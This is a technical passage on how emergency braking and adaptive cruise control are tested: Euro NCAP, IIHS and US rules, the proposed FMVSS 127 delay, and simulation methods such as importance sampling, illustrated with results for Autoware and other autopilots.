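Instruments record position to within 3 cm and speed to within 0.1 km/h, at least 100 times a second. When the car has slowed by 5 km/h, the accelerator must be released, so that the system does not treat pedal pressure as a driver's attempt to override the braking. Nobody touches the brake pedal. The run ends when the car stops or reaches an imaginary box around the target, and the result is the speed at which it enters the box.

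For a 60 km/h run, the score depends on that speed as follows:

| Impact speed | Colour | Share of the points |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | Green | 100% |
| Up to 10 km/h | Yellow | 75% |
| Over 10, up to 20 km/h | Orange | 50% |
| Over 20, up to 30 km/h | Brown | 25% |
| Over 30 km/h | Red | 0 |

A car approaching at 60 km/h loses half the points if it brakes at 9 m/s² but starts 0.06 s too late to avoid the target. It covers one metre in that time, so it hits the target at 15 km/h.

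The laboratory drives only a sample of the possible runs. Before testing, the manufacturer predicts a colour for every combination of speed and sideways position. For each of the three rear-end scenarios, Euro NCAP draws three combinations at random from the standard range and two from an extended range, leaving out those predicted red. It allows 2 km/h of tolerance because results differ between laboratories. If a run does not match the prediction, the manufacturer can pay for two more, and both must succeed.

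The penalty for a wrong prediction depends on the evidence supporting it. A manufacturer that gave no supporting evidence scores nothing for the standard range if only one of the three runs matches its predictions. In the same case, a manufacturer with accepted simulations keeps a third of the score. This is a sensible way to cover hundreds of combinations with few runs, since a manufacturer that exaggerates can't know which predictions the laboratory will check.

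### The programmes compared

The table covers tests with another car as the target and gives speeds in km/h. The US NCAP limits are those that applied to 2022 cars. NTSB investigators compared these limits with the speeds of the two BlueCruise crashes.

| Test | Stopped target | Slower target | Braking target | Cut-out | Light | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP, AEB | 10–50 by AEB; 60–80 by AEB or a warning | 30–80 behind 20; 90–130 behind a target 60 slower | 30–130, 1 s headway, target brakes at 4 m/s² | None | Day | Points by impact speed |
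| Euro NCAP, ACC alone | 60–130, straight and curve | 60–130 behind 20; 70–130 behind 60 | 55 behind 50, target brakes at 4 m/s² | 70 behind 50; 90 behind 70; lead leaves at 3 s TTC | Day | Full point for no contact, half for slowing by over 15 |
| Euro NCAP, ACC with AEB | As for ACC | As for ACC | As for ACC | Same speeds; lead leaves at 2 s TTC | Day | Full point for no contact, half for slowing by over 30 |
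| IIHS, AEB | Up to 69 (43 mph) | None | None | None | Day | Grade from good to poor |
| US NCAP for 2022 cars | AEB to 40 (25 mph); warning to 72 (45 mph) | Yes | Yes | None | Day | Separate limits for each scenario |
| FMVSS 127, AEB | 10–80; 70–100 with some driver braking | 40–80 behind 20; 70–100 with some driver braking | 50 or 80, gap 12–40 m, target brakes at 3–5 m/s² | None | Day | No contact |
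| UN Regulation 157, Level 3 | Up to the system's top speed | Following across the speed range | Lead vehicle brakes hard | Yes, stopped obstacle | Within the system's set conditions | No contact |

Similar speed ranges, such as "60–130", test different things depending on the function. In an AEB test, the car should do nothing until a collision looks likely, and may then brake as hard as its tyres allow. In an ACC test, only comfortable braking earns points, so the car has to detect the target much earlier.

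### Emergency braking tests

In Euro NCAP's stopped-target test, AEB has to work unaided only up to 50 km/h. Between 60 and 80 km/h, the manufacturer may rely on the forward collision warning instead. A robot then brakes in place of a driver, pressing the pedal 1.2 s after the warning, hard enough for about 4 m/s² in ordinary conditions. At 80 km/h, a car braking at 4 m/s² has to start at a TTC of 2.8 s to stop in time. With the robot's delay, the warning has to come at a TTC of 4.0 s, at the very start of the run. If the warning comes later, the car can still avoid the target, but only if its brake support adds to the robot's braking.

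In the slower-target test, the car drives at up to 130 km/h but never closes on the target at more than 60 km/h, because in runs above 80 km/h the target's speed is raised by the same amount as the car's. Braking from 130 km/h behind a target at 70 km/h is therefore much like braking from 60 km/h towards a stopped car. The stopped car is still the harder test for the sensors, because software recognises moving vehicles more easily.

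The braking-target test gets easier with speed. The cars start one second apart, so the gap is 14 m at 50 km/h and 28 m at 100 km/h, and the target always brakes at 4 m/s². If the follower reaches 9 m/s² as soon as it brakes, it can wait about 2.0 s at 50 km/h and 2.8 s at 100 km/h before braking and still avoid a collision. A good result at high speed is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

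FMVSS 127 is stricter here, allowing a gap of only 12 m at 80 km/h with the target braking at up to 5 m/s². The follower has a margin of about 1.5 s, compared with 2.5 s in Euro NCAP's version at the same speed. Euro NCAP offers a few points for harder variants, in which the headway changes by half a second or the target's braking by 2 m/s².

Those variants belong to what Euro NCAP calls robustness layers. Other layers turn the stopped target by up to 20 degrees or replace the robots with a relaxed, inattentive human. Rain, fog, low sun and darkness are layers too, but the manufacturer normally covers them with data from real driving, and the laboratory doesn't repeat them on the track.

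The robustness layers add little to the score. The three rear-end scenarios are worth 6.5 points, of which the stopped target accounts for 1.5. Its eight robustness layers share 0.15 points, so a manufacturer that shows its car brakes for a stopped vehicle in the dark gains about 0.02 points. A gain that small seems unlikely to persuade manufacturers to improve a sensor.

### Cruise control tests and the cut-out

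Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) tests ACC by itself. The laboratory sets the shortest following distance and counts only braking of up to 5 m/s², with a 10% tolerance. If AEB has to activate, the car can still earn half a point, provided ACC had already reduced the car's speed by more than 15 km/h.

The fastest stopped-target run is at 130 km/h. Braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 130 m to stop, so ACC has to start braking 3.6 s before the car would otherwise hit the target, which it has never detected moving. An ACC system with the American Mach-E's 65 mph (105 km/h) cut-off would score no points at 110, 120 or 130 km/h.

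One of these tests takes place in a gentle curve, with the target just inside the bend. Others check what the car does after following a lead vehicle to a standstill. After five seconds, a tester puts a pedestrian dummy between the two vehicles, and the lead vehicle drives away. The car must stay stopped. In a second run, the driver looks away from the road, and the car may restart only after the driver has looked back for at least half a second. Cars that pass both earn the full point, and those that always wait for the driver to confirm earn half a point.

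In the cut-out test, a lead vehicle about the size of a small SUV moves into the next lane without indicating, 3 s before it would hit a car in its path. The laboratory runs the test with ACC set to 70 km/h behind a lead vehicle at 50 km/h, and with ACC set to 90 km/h behind one at 70 km/h.

Sources disagree about whether the revealed car is moving. The NTSB describes it as moving, both in its analysis and in a footnote to the October 2025 version of the protocol. Humanetics, which makes target platforms and driving robots, gives its speed as zero in a 2020 summary, *Euro NCAP AD Highway Assist Systems, Test & Assessment Protocol*. The July 2026 protocol shows that the car is stationary. Its overview lists 50 and 70 km/h under "target speed", but in the detailed instructions those are the speeds of the lead vehicle, which must steer around "the stationary GVT", the soft target. The NTSB probably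 took "target speed" in the overview to mean the speed of the revealed car.

Even with the correction, the test is a poor guide to the BlueCruise crashes, which happened at 116 to 120 km/h. A car following a lead vehicle at 70 km/h will normally have slowed to 70 km/h, whatever speed the driver has set. The NTSB also concluded that the San Antonio crash was not a true cut-out, because the car that swerved was at least five seconds ahead of the Ford. It could not tell whether the Philadelphia crash was a true cut-out.

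Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) adds a harder version, in which the lead vehicle leaves only 2 s before impact and the car may use AEB as well as ACC. Suppose that the follower is one second behind, the lead vehicle is 4.5 m long, and the software recognises the stopped car one second after the lead vehicle starts to move across. The braking needed depends heavily on speed:

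| Speed of both cars | Lead leaves at 3 s TTC | Lead leaves at 2 s TTC |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 1.6 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² |
| 70 km/h | 3.0 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² |
| 120 km/h | 5.3 m/s² | 7.8 m/s² |

At the tested speeds, even the harder version requires no more braking than ACC is allowed to use. At 120 km/h, it requires emergency braking, with little time to spare.

The combined test feeds into a separate grade for assisted driving, from Entry to Very Good, which doesn't directly change a car's stars. A car needs 160 of the 200 available points for the top grade. The cut-outs that reveal a car are together worth at most 4 points, so a car could hit the target in every one and still be graded Very Good. Unlike the other programmes in the table, this one caps a car's credit for assistance at its score for keeping the driver engaged, so better ACC can't make up for weak driver monitoring.

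NHTSA has tried a similar manoeuvre at lower speeds. In 2019, it published for comment a draft test procedure for traffic jam assist, a Level 2 function for slow traffic. In one scenario, the lead vehicle changes lanes and reveals a stopped vehicle ahead of the follower. The 40 km/h row in the table shows why this mainly tests recognition. Any car can brake hard enough to stop if its software quickly identifies the object as a vehicle in its lane. The draft is a research procedure and sets no requirement for cars on sale.

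### The American standard and its deadline

FMVSS 127 makes automatic emergency braking (AEB) a legal requirement rather than only a rated feature. According to the NTSB, a car must avoid all contact with a lead vehicle, including a stopped one, at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), and AEB must at least activate at up to 90.1 mph (145 km/h). In tests at up to 80 km/h, the car brakes by itself. In the fastest tests, a robot also presses the brake, but not hard enough to avoid the crash without AEB. The NTSB says these requirements also apply at night with low-beam headlights, although the standard's tests in darkness mainly involve pedestrians.

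Between 62 and 90.1 mph, the standard doesn't specify how much the car must slow down. A system that braked a tenth of a second before impact would seem to comply. The stopped-vehicle case in the running example, at 30 m/s (67 mph), is in this range.

A car built to pass the test at 62 mph should also reduce the risk of injury at higher speeds. The NTSB calculates that such a car has to start braking at least 146 feet (45 m) from a stopped vehicle, assuming 1 g of braking that takes 0.2 s to build up. If it started braking at the same distance from 74 mph, it would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph. The NTSB cites crash research in which the risk of serious or fatal injury falls from about 76% at an impact speed of 74 mph to less than 1% at 39 mph. This benefit depends on the software detecting the vehicle from as far away at 74 mph as at 62 mph, which the standard does not guarantee.

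The rule's content has changed little since May 2024. In November 2024, NHTSA clarified the requirements for warning signals, corrected an error in a pedestrian scenario and removed unnecessary wording from the lead-vehicle test. It kept the compliance date of 1 September 2029 for most manufacturers. NHTSA (2025) then delayed the effective date of those amendments because the new president had ordered a freeze on pending regulations.

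On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking (AEB) from 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts it. The headline of the announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, wrongly suggests that the change is final. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add a procedure to check that AEB detects its own malfunctions. NHTSA is asking for data on whether the requirements are practicable and on the risks of unexpected braking, so the performance rules could also change.

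NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, argues that automatic emergency braking (AEB) "has not progressed as much as expected". The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety disagrees (*Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, 2026). In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes the group as calling the delay to the AEB rule unnecessary and puzzling, given that NHTSA's parent department is speeding up approval of automated vehicles that depend on automatic braking.

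NHTSA's case is harder to accept without figures because, as the NTSB recalls, the agency wrote in its 2023 proposal for the standard that its 2020 research had shown tests at higher speeds to be practicable. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a summary by the law firm Nelson Mullins, gives the agency's estimate that the standard would prevent at least 360 deaths and more than 24,000 injuries a year. However, a legal standard requires a car to avoid contact in every run, not just in most. A manufacturer whose car fails once may face a recall, whereas in a consumer rating the car would lose a few points.

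### Recent results

NHTSA's evidence for the delay is a preliminary finding from US NCAP tests that 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement includes no model names or failure rates, and it doesn't separate results for car and pedestrian targets, so we can't tell from it how far the industry is from meeting the lead-vehicle part of the standard.

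The original IIHS test used speeds up to 25 mph (40 km/h). By the early 2020s nearly every new car passed it, so IIHS raised the top speed to 43 mph and added motorcycle and lorry-trailer targets. When it tried the new test on ten small SUVs in 2024, only the Subaru Forester earned the top rating of good. The Honda CR-V and Toyota RAV4 were rated acceptable, three models were rated marginal, and the Chevrolet Equinox, Mazda CX-5, Mitsubishi Eclipse Cross and Volkswagen Taos were rated poor. A year later, IIHS had tested 30 models from 2025 and rated 22 of them good or acceptable.

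IIHS tested different sets of vehicles, so the improvement partly reflects which ones it chose. Still, the results suggest that manufacturers can improve quickly when a test becomes harder. They also show that passing at 25 mph was a poor predictor of performance at 43 mph.

The NTSB reports that the 2022 Mach-E did well in the AEB tests of all three consumer programmes, yet AEB did not brake in either BlueCruise crash, which did not surprise the investigators. Euro NCAP ran the fastest stopped-vehicle test at the time, at 80 km/h, roughly 40 km/h slower than the cars that crashed.

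Chinese tests of driver assistance support the same conclusion, although they cover more than car following. In July 2025, the car website Dongchedi tested 36 cars with Level 2 systems in six hazardous situations on a closed stretch of motorway. No car handled all six, and the best two, both Teslas, handled five. This was a media test rather than a government programme, and a single score for six different hazards is a poor measure of how a car handles any one of them. The test is useful because it took place on a real motorway with staged roadworks and other traffic, where cars that do well in ordinary ratings often failed.

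### What the tests miss, and why

The test target has the same shape and radar reflection everywhere so that laboratories can compare results. Every manufacturer therefore knows the target, and developers can buy one to practise with. A lorry with an unusual rear end, or a car parked at an angle with its boot open, may look quite different to the software. Euro NCAP asks for evidence about other vehicle types and appearances, but accepts it from the manufacturer's own driving data.

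The test surroundings are also simpler than a real road. Euro NCAP bans overhead structures and reflective objects because they could disturb the sensors, but Ford feared its software would mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars. On an empty track, the target is the only large stationary object ahead, so a car can pass without being able to distinguish a stopped car from a sign or bridge. A manufacturer could even improve its score by making the system brake more readily. Euro NCAP partly guards against this by requiring a dossier on false alarms for cars that reduce their speed by more than 35 km/h.

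Testers use dry asphalt because water depth is hard to reproduce, and a small change in grip would mask the differences between cars. They limit wind for a similar reason, since a gust can move the soft target or the car. From 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 9 m/s² stops in 15 m, but on a wet road that allows only 5 m/s² it needs 28 m. AEB timed for the track would therefore brake too late on the wet road unless it could estimate the grip.

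The small number of runs is the weakness that gets the least attention. Five successful runs in one scenario are weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed at random one time in ten would achieve this 59% of the time. Even one that failed 45% of the time would do so about once in twenty attempts. Real failures tend to cluster in particular conditions, such as low sun or an odd viewing angle, rather than occur at random, and repeating the same run in good weather wouldn't find them either. More runs would help mostly if each one differed from the last, which is the idea behind Euro NCAP's random draw.

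Euro NCAP excludes braking-target runs above 100 km/h from its regular programme because of the target platforms' "dynamic limitations" and the risk of harm to people, the car and the equipment. For some ACC runs, the laboratory may use a real car as the target, but only if the manufacturer predicts that ACC will avoid it. The driver must abort the run if ACC has not begun to brake by about 3 s before impact.

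For the excluded speeds, Euro NCAP picks cases at random, and the manufacturer must supply results for them from its own track tests or from simulation. Euro NCAP may check any of these results with a physical test. A manufacturer that chooses simulation must use it for the whole scenario, so that the laboratory's runs at lower speeds can reveal whether the simulation overstates the car's performance.

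## Choosing and searching for test cases in simulation

A simulator can run cases that are too fast or too dangerous for a test track, but somebody still has to choose them. Imitating ordinary driving until something goes wrong takes too long, even on a computer, because ordinary driving is very safe.

American drivers cover about 530,000 miles for each police-reported crash and nearly 100 million for each fatal one, according to Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016) in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*. If 28.5% of the police-reported crashes are rear-end crashes, as in 2023, drivers have one rear-end crash about every 1.9 million miles. Estimating that rate to within 20% at 80% confidence takes about 41 crashes, because the relative uncertainty of an estimate based on n randomly occurring crashes is about 1.28/√n. Human drivers would have to cover roughly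 76 million miles to have that many rear-end crashes, and a safer system would need more.

Even hard braking is uncommon. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) searched drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways and found 20,351 cases in which a lead vehicle slowed down. The lead vehicle braked harder than 2 m/s² in only 482 of these cases, and none of the recordings contained a collision or near-collision.

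### Describing a braking lead vehicle

To make cases more dangerous, testers need numbers they can change. Four seem enough to describe a case in which the lead vehicle brakes: its initial speed, the speed it loses, the time this takes and the initial gap. For example, both vehicles travel at 30 m/s, and the lead vehicle then loses 10 m/s in 4 s, an average deceleration of 2.5 m/s².

Some combinations of speed loss and duration are physically impossible. A lead vehicle that loses 20 m/s in 1 s would have to brake at 20 m/s², about twice what tyres allow, and a tester who draws the two values independently will get such cases. The tester can avoid this by drawing the average deceleration instead of the duration and capping it at the physical limit.

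The four numbers also don't describe how the braking varies over time. The lead vehicle in the example might brake steadily at 2.5 m/s², or at 7 m/s² for the first second and 1 m/s² for the other three. If the follower starts to brake at 5 m/s² one second after the lead vehicle does, the gap shrinks by 2.5 m in the steady case and 9.6 m in the uneven case. With an initial gap of 6 m, only the uneven case ends in a crash, although all four numbers are the same.

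De Gelder and Op den Camp measured how often this kind of simplification changes a result. They simulated each of the 482 braking events at ten initial headways, from 2 s down to 0.2 s, which gave 4,820 runs. Four reference driver models controlled the following vehicle. They then replaced each recorded speed curve with a simplified one and checked whether the same runs still failed. They used three definitions of failure: a collision, a TTC below 1 s, and a brake threat number above 0.8.

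In one simplification, similar to the description in UN Regulation 157, the lead vehicle slowed from its initial speed to its final speed at a constant rate equal to the average deceleration. With most combinations of driver model and failure definition, this version missed many of the failures that occurred with the recorded curves. A smoother, wave-shaped braking curve also did poorly.

The best alternative used singular value decomposition, a statistical technique that finds a few typical curve shapes and describes each recording as a weighted sum of them. With three parameters, it gave much better agreement than the regulation's three, and with five it gave the best agreement in every comparison. However, a weight is harder to interpret than a speed or a deceleration, so an engineer may struggle to say what range it should have.

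The results also depend heavily on which driver model is simulated. The competent and careful driver crashed in 1,303 of the 4,820 runs, and the Fuzzy Safety Model crashed in 15. Unlike the regulation's current model, this version of the competent and careful driver waits for the TTC to fall below 2 s, so the counts don't show how the current model would perform.

Simplifying test cases can also produce failures that the original cases do not contain. Treating a cut-in as instantaneous gave the follower less time to react than in reality, and many runs became critical only for that reason. In cut-outs, assuming constant speeds and an instantaneous lane change had the opposite effect, and simulations with the Fuzzy Safety Model and RSS as drivers missed almost all of the failures.

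More parameters are not always better, because each one makes it harder to estimate how common a case is and to cover the whole range. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that testers also keep replaying recorded events without simplifying them. They want Regulation 157 to require a justification for the chosen parameters. This seems a modest request, since the choice can turn a fail into a pass.

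Software can partly automate turning a description into runnable test cases. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a formal description, such as one car starting 10 to 20 m behind another in the same lane. A logic solver finds a sequence of manoeuvres that fits the description, a motion planner turns it into realistic trajectories, and a monitor checks the finished run against the description. This takes minutes and yields many variants. But the software assumes that every vehicle starts from a standstill, which is awkward for motorway following, and it does not search for the variants most likely to cause a crash.

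### Importance sampling

One way to get more crashes is to make dangerous behaviour common in the simulation and correct for this afterwards. Statisticians call it importance sampling. Let f(x) be the probability of case x in real traffic and f\*(x) its probability in the simulation:

- Weight L(x) = f(x) / f\*(x)
- Estimated crash probability = (1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · L(xᵢ)

The sum covers all n runs, and I is 1 if a run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. A crash in a case that the testers made 5,000 times more common therefore counts as 1/5,000 of a crash.

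For example, suppose that the lead vehicle brakes hard in one following event in 10,000, and that the vehicle under test crashes in 5% of those events and in no others. The true crash probability is 5 in a million. The testers make the lead vehicle brake hard in half of all runs and give each of those runs a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 runs, about 500 involve hard braking and 25 end in a crash. The estimate is 25 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is again 5 in a million. To estimate the crash probability to within 20% at 80% confidence, the testers need about 1,600 runs, compared with 8.2 million if they imitated ordinary driving.

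The method works badly when the system fails in situations where nobody expected it to. Suppose the same vehicle also crashes in one event in 100,000 when the lead vehicle brakes gently. Gentle braking is so common that this triples the true crash probability, to 15 in a million. But 500 gentle runs have only a 0.5% chance of including such a crash, so the testers will almost always report 5 in a million. If one does occur, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to more than 100 times the true value. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of the whole test, but the result of a single test can be far off.

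### Accelerated evaluation of car following

Zhao and colleagues at the University of Michigan applied importance sampling to car following in 2016. They extracted 163,332 following events from 1.3 million miles of everyday driving. Each event lasted more than 50 s and included no lane changes or cut-ins. They used the events to build a random model of the lead vehicle, in which its next acceleration depends on its current acceleration and speed, plus a random term drawn from a normal distribution. The simulated vehicle under test used a controller that targeted a 2 s headway.

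The researchers provoked crashes by shifting the random term at every time step. To choose the shifts, they calculated the most probable series of lead-vehicle accelerations that would cause a crash at a given moment, and they varied that moment at random. The table shows how many runs each method needed to get within 20% at 80% confidence.

| Event | Ordinary driving | Importance sampling | Speed-up |
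|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 430 million | 3,840 | 112,000 |
| Moderate to fatal injury | 420 million | 3,100 | 135,000 |
| Gap below 9 m | 1.07 million | 3,260 | 328 |

The two methods converged on the same rates. The gain is largest for the rarest events, as in the worked example. The 430 million ordinary runs imply a crash rate of about one in ten million.

Making the lead vehicle more erratic by drawing its accelerations evenly from a wide range gave no usable estimate after a million runs, because the speeding up and slowing down mostly cancelled out. The calculated shifts produced a more dangerous pattern, in which the lead vehicle pulls away, the follower accelerates to catch up, and the lead vehicle brakes hard just as the follower overshoots. Euro NCAP's braking-target test doesn't include this pattern, because both cars start at a steady speed.

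The speed-up is impressive, but the estimated crash rate is less convincing. With the fitted constants, the lead vehicle's acceleration has a standard deviation of about 0.75 m/s², so braking at 4 m/s² is more than five standard deviations from the mean and almost never happens in the model. Real drivers probably brake that hard much more often. The researchers had smoothed the measured accelerations over 1.6 s, which hides short, sharp braking. The 163,332 recorded events are also far too few to support an estimate of one crash in ten million runs.

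*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), from the same university, replaces the single lead vehicle with a simulation of a whole town's traffic. The surrounding vehicles behave like recorded human drivers but make dangerous manoeuvres more often, at moments chosen to challenge the vehicle under test. The same kind of weighting recovers the real-world crash rate. In this simulation, dangerous following can develop from another event, such as a cut-in, which the 2016 method excluded.

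### Measuring the share of dangerous cases

All of these estimates need the probability of each case in real traffic, and there is little data on rare cases. In the safety evaluation for which they fitted six production cars, Zhou and colleagues define a space of possible cases and calculate what share of its volume is dangerous, without using these probabilities.

A case consists of the initial gap (5 to 100 m), the two initial speeds (0 to 40 m/s) and the lead vehicle's acceleration in each 0.2 s step (−4 to +2 m/s²), so a 5-second case has 28 numbers. A case is dangerous if the time to collision (TTC) falls to 1 s or less at any point. In principle, the crash rate is the sum of the same dangerous cases weighted by their probability, whereas the volume-based measure counts them equally.

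If the car-following law is linear, as the ACC law is, the safe cases form a convex set, which means that any case on a straight line between two safe cases is also safe. The proof is short:

- Under a linear law, the gap and both speeds at every step are sums of the starting values and the lead vehicle's accelerations, each multiplied by a constant.
- The condition that TTC exceeds η seconds can be written as d > η(v − u), which is linear too. It cuts the space in two along a flat surface.
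- The safe set is the region on the safe side of every such surface, and a region of this kind is always convex.

Convexity makes an exact calculation possible, but only for very short cases. With the published ACC law and a 1.5 s headway, the exact method took 36 minutes for cases lasting 1 s and exceeded its one-hour limit for cases lasting 2 s. For the 1 s cases, random sampling with up to a million samples took 18 seconds and gave nearly the same answer, 6.7% instead of 6.8%. Two approximate methods designed for convex shapes were slower and less accurate, so the theorem has had little practical benefit so far.

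The calculation also handles braking limits in a questionable way. It requires both vehicles' accelerations to stay between −4 and +2 m/s², so the exact version excludes any case in which the law would make the follower brake harder than 4 m/s². Many of those cases are emergencies. A more realistic model would keep them and cap the braking, but the cap would make the law nonlinear and the proof would fail.

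With the same ACC law, 3.6% of cases lasting 0.2 s are dangerous, compared with 17.2% of those lasting 5 s. Almost all of the dangerous 0.2 s cases must be dangerous from the start, since no controller can change much in that time. The percentages are therefore useful only for comparing systems, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

From safest to least safe, the six production cars ranked roughly C, E, D, B, F, A. This is exactly the order of their fitted speed gains, so the ranking adds little to the fitted constants. It also omits sensing delay, missed detections and AEB, which may well matter more in the real cars.

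Zhou and colleagues argue that for good systems the volume-based ranking will usually match the ranking by crash rate. This assumes that the cases in which only one of two cars fails are about equally probable for both, which may not hold. One car might fail only at a 5 m gap and a closing speed of 40 m/s, which almost never occurs, and another in a smaller set of cases that drivers meet every week. The volume-based measure would rank the second car higher, even though it would crash more often.

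### Testing at the edge of what is possible

Another approach is to calculate where safe driving stops being possible and test just inside that limit. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) do this in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* for the open-source autopilots Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL. They leave out plain following in one lane as the easier task. In their test cases, the car approaches a merge, a lane change or a junction, and another vehicle is ahead on the far side, in the worst case standing still.

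The method needs to know how the car brakes and accelerates. Let B(v) be the distance the autopilot needs to stop from speed v. At a junction with a yield sign, the limits are:

- While the car waits for a chance to go, B(v) must be no more than the distance to the junction.
- If it goes, its speed on leaving the junction must be low enough to stop behind the vehicle ahead.
- A crossing vehicle at the speed limit must be far enough away not to arrive before the car has cleared the junction.

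A case is critical when the available distances only just satisfy these limits. An autopilot that passes a critical case should also pass every case with more room, so a few tests could replace many. Li and colleagues start with distances at 40 m intervals, up to 320 m, and use smaller intervals wherever the autopilot switches between waiting and going.

The measured stopping distance from 15 m/s is 31.7 m for Apollo, 29.8 m for Autoware and 15.8 m for Carla. For a lane change at that speed with a stopped vehicle 25 m beyond the merging point, the method would treat the case as fair for Carla and impossible for Apollo. This is generous to Apollo, whose stopping distance corresponds to an average deceleration of only 3.5 m/s². Real tyres allow much harder braking, so the limit reflects the autopilot's gentle braking.

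The stopping distances also show that testing only from high speed can be misleading. Apollo stops from 20 m/s in 50 m, covering the last 20.4 m after it has slowed to 15 m/s. But if it starts braking at 15 m/s, it needs 31.7 m, because its braking takes time to build up. At 15 m/s with a stopped vehicle 25 m ahead, it can therefore stop in time only if it is already braking. Autoware and Carla behave the same way, but LGSVL does not.

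Li and colleagues found major defects in the autopilots, including collisions, software failures and broken traffic rules. Most of the collisions happened when a car changed from approaching cautiously to going ahead, because the software overestimated what the car could do. An autopilot that passed a critical case could still fail easier ones. Sometimes an autopilot went ahead safely with little room but crashed, broke a rule or failed to move when it had more.

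The evidence on approaching a vehicle ahead is more limited, because the researchers classify only collisions with the crossing or merging vehicle. The vehicle ahead matters because a car that goes with too little room behind that vehicle has to stop in the junction or hit it. Random simulation would rarely place a stopped vehicle at the distance where it is difficult to decide whether to go.

### Autoware in a simulated town

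The University of Michigan researchers published the latest version of their tests in October 2026, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source Level 4 ADS, in a simulation of the university's Mcity test site. One part of the programme checks 14 separate skills, including following a lead vehicle.

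In the following test, Autoware starts from a standstill behind a stationary vehicle. The lead vehicle accelerates, holds a steady speed until the gap settles, and brakes to a stop. The researchers vary the acceleration, the speed and the braking. They grade each case by the deceleration needed to avoid a crash, compared with what human drivers do:

- Low risk: 0.26 to 1.91 m/s²
- Medium risk: 1.91 to 4.03 m/s²
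- High risk: 4.03 to 7.06 m/s²

They left out cases below this range as trivial and cases above it as impossible on a typical dry road. They ran each of the remaining 40 cases three times. Autoware had no collisions in the 120 runs, but it was very cautious.

| | Range | Median | What the researchers call normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before restarting | 1.9–2.9 s | 2.0 s | 0.8–2.0 s |
| Minimum headway at steady speed | 5.5–9.4 s | 8.5 s | 0.9–2.2 s |
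| Gap when braking begins | 17–60 m | 41 m | 5–10 m |
| Gap after stopping | 7.4–7.8 m | 7.5 m | 1–3 m |

If every car kept an 8.5 s headway at Autoware's free-driving speed of 8.3 m/s (30 km/h), a lane would carry only about 400 vehicles an hour. The restart delay is close to a human driver's, so most of the lost capacity comes from the gap between cars.

The long gap also made the test easy. The researchers control the lead vehicle but not the distance at which Autoware follows it. If both cars travel at 8.3 m/s with a gap of 41 m and the lead vehicle brakes at 7 m/s², the hardest braking in the test, the follower still has 46 m to stop and needs to brake at only 0.75 m/s². Passing the test shows that Autoware keeps its distance, but is little evidence that it can handle an emergency at a normal headway.

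The cut-in test gives a better idea of that, because another car sets the gap. Autoware had no collisions in those 108 runs either. It braked at an average of 1.7 to 2.1 m/s² in every run, although the braking required ranged from 0.1 to 4.9 m/s². It seems to apply much the same moderate braking whether the danger is slight or severe. Autoware also passed a test with a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane, usually stopping more than 5 m short of it.

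Autoware passed six of the 14 skills and failed the other eight. A single collision counts as a failure. It hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs and an oncoming vehicle that strayed into its lane in 71%.

The researchers also ran Autoware for about 3,500 laps in simulated traffic, using the weighted method described above. The estimated crash rate was one per 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Some of the crashes were rear-end collisions, although the following test had produced none. At this rate, ordinary simulation would produce 41 crashes in about 14,000 miles, so importance sampling would be more useful for a system that rarely crashes.

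To simplify these tests, Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave Autoware the exact position and speed of every object. Its clean record in following is therefore not evidence that it would detect the lead vehicle, recognise that it had stopped or place it in the correct lane.

### Modelled sensors and modelled drivers

A failure in simulation is usually more informative than a success. If the software is given the exact position of everything around the car, has room to stop and still crashes, the fault must lie in its decisions or its control of the car. In one of the simulated laps, another car edged into a small roundabout, and Autoware planned a new path and got stuck. The Michigan researchers reported the problem to Autoware's developers, who fixed it.

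A success in simulation may not carry over to the road, because the simulation leaves things out. Developers can add synthetic camera, radar or lidar data, and Liu and colleagues suggest using commercial packages for this as more systems go directly from sensor data to driving decisions. The synthetic data would have to reproduce the mistakes real sensors make, for example with a dark lorry at night or a stopped car under a bridge. Checking this requires recordings of the same rare situations, and developers would have less need for the simulation if they had many such recordings.

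The simulated drivers raise a similar problem. The Michigan simulation produces 2.93 crashes per million miles for human drivers, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records, and roughly matches the mix of crash types. But the researchers had no real data to check its traffic density, speeds or waiting times. Human drivers may also behave differently around an automated car. Many would move into a 40 m gap at city speeds, but the car-following test included no drivers who could do so.

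Track tests can remove some of the modelling. The Michigan researchers put Autoware in a Lincoln and ran it at Mcity among virtual vehicles, so the brakes, tyres and steering were real. Autoware crashed there too, including into a virtual car that ran a red light. But it again received the exact positions of the other vehicles.

Modelling errors matter most for systems that rarely crash. In the simulation by Zhao and colleagues, the controller always received the exact gap to the lead vehicle and crashed about once in ten million runs. If its sensors had lost the lead vehicle in one run in 100,000, and each loss had led to a crash, crashes would have been about 100 times as frequent.

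## Failing to detect or understand the vehicle ahead

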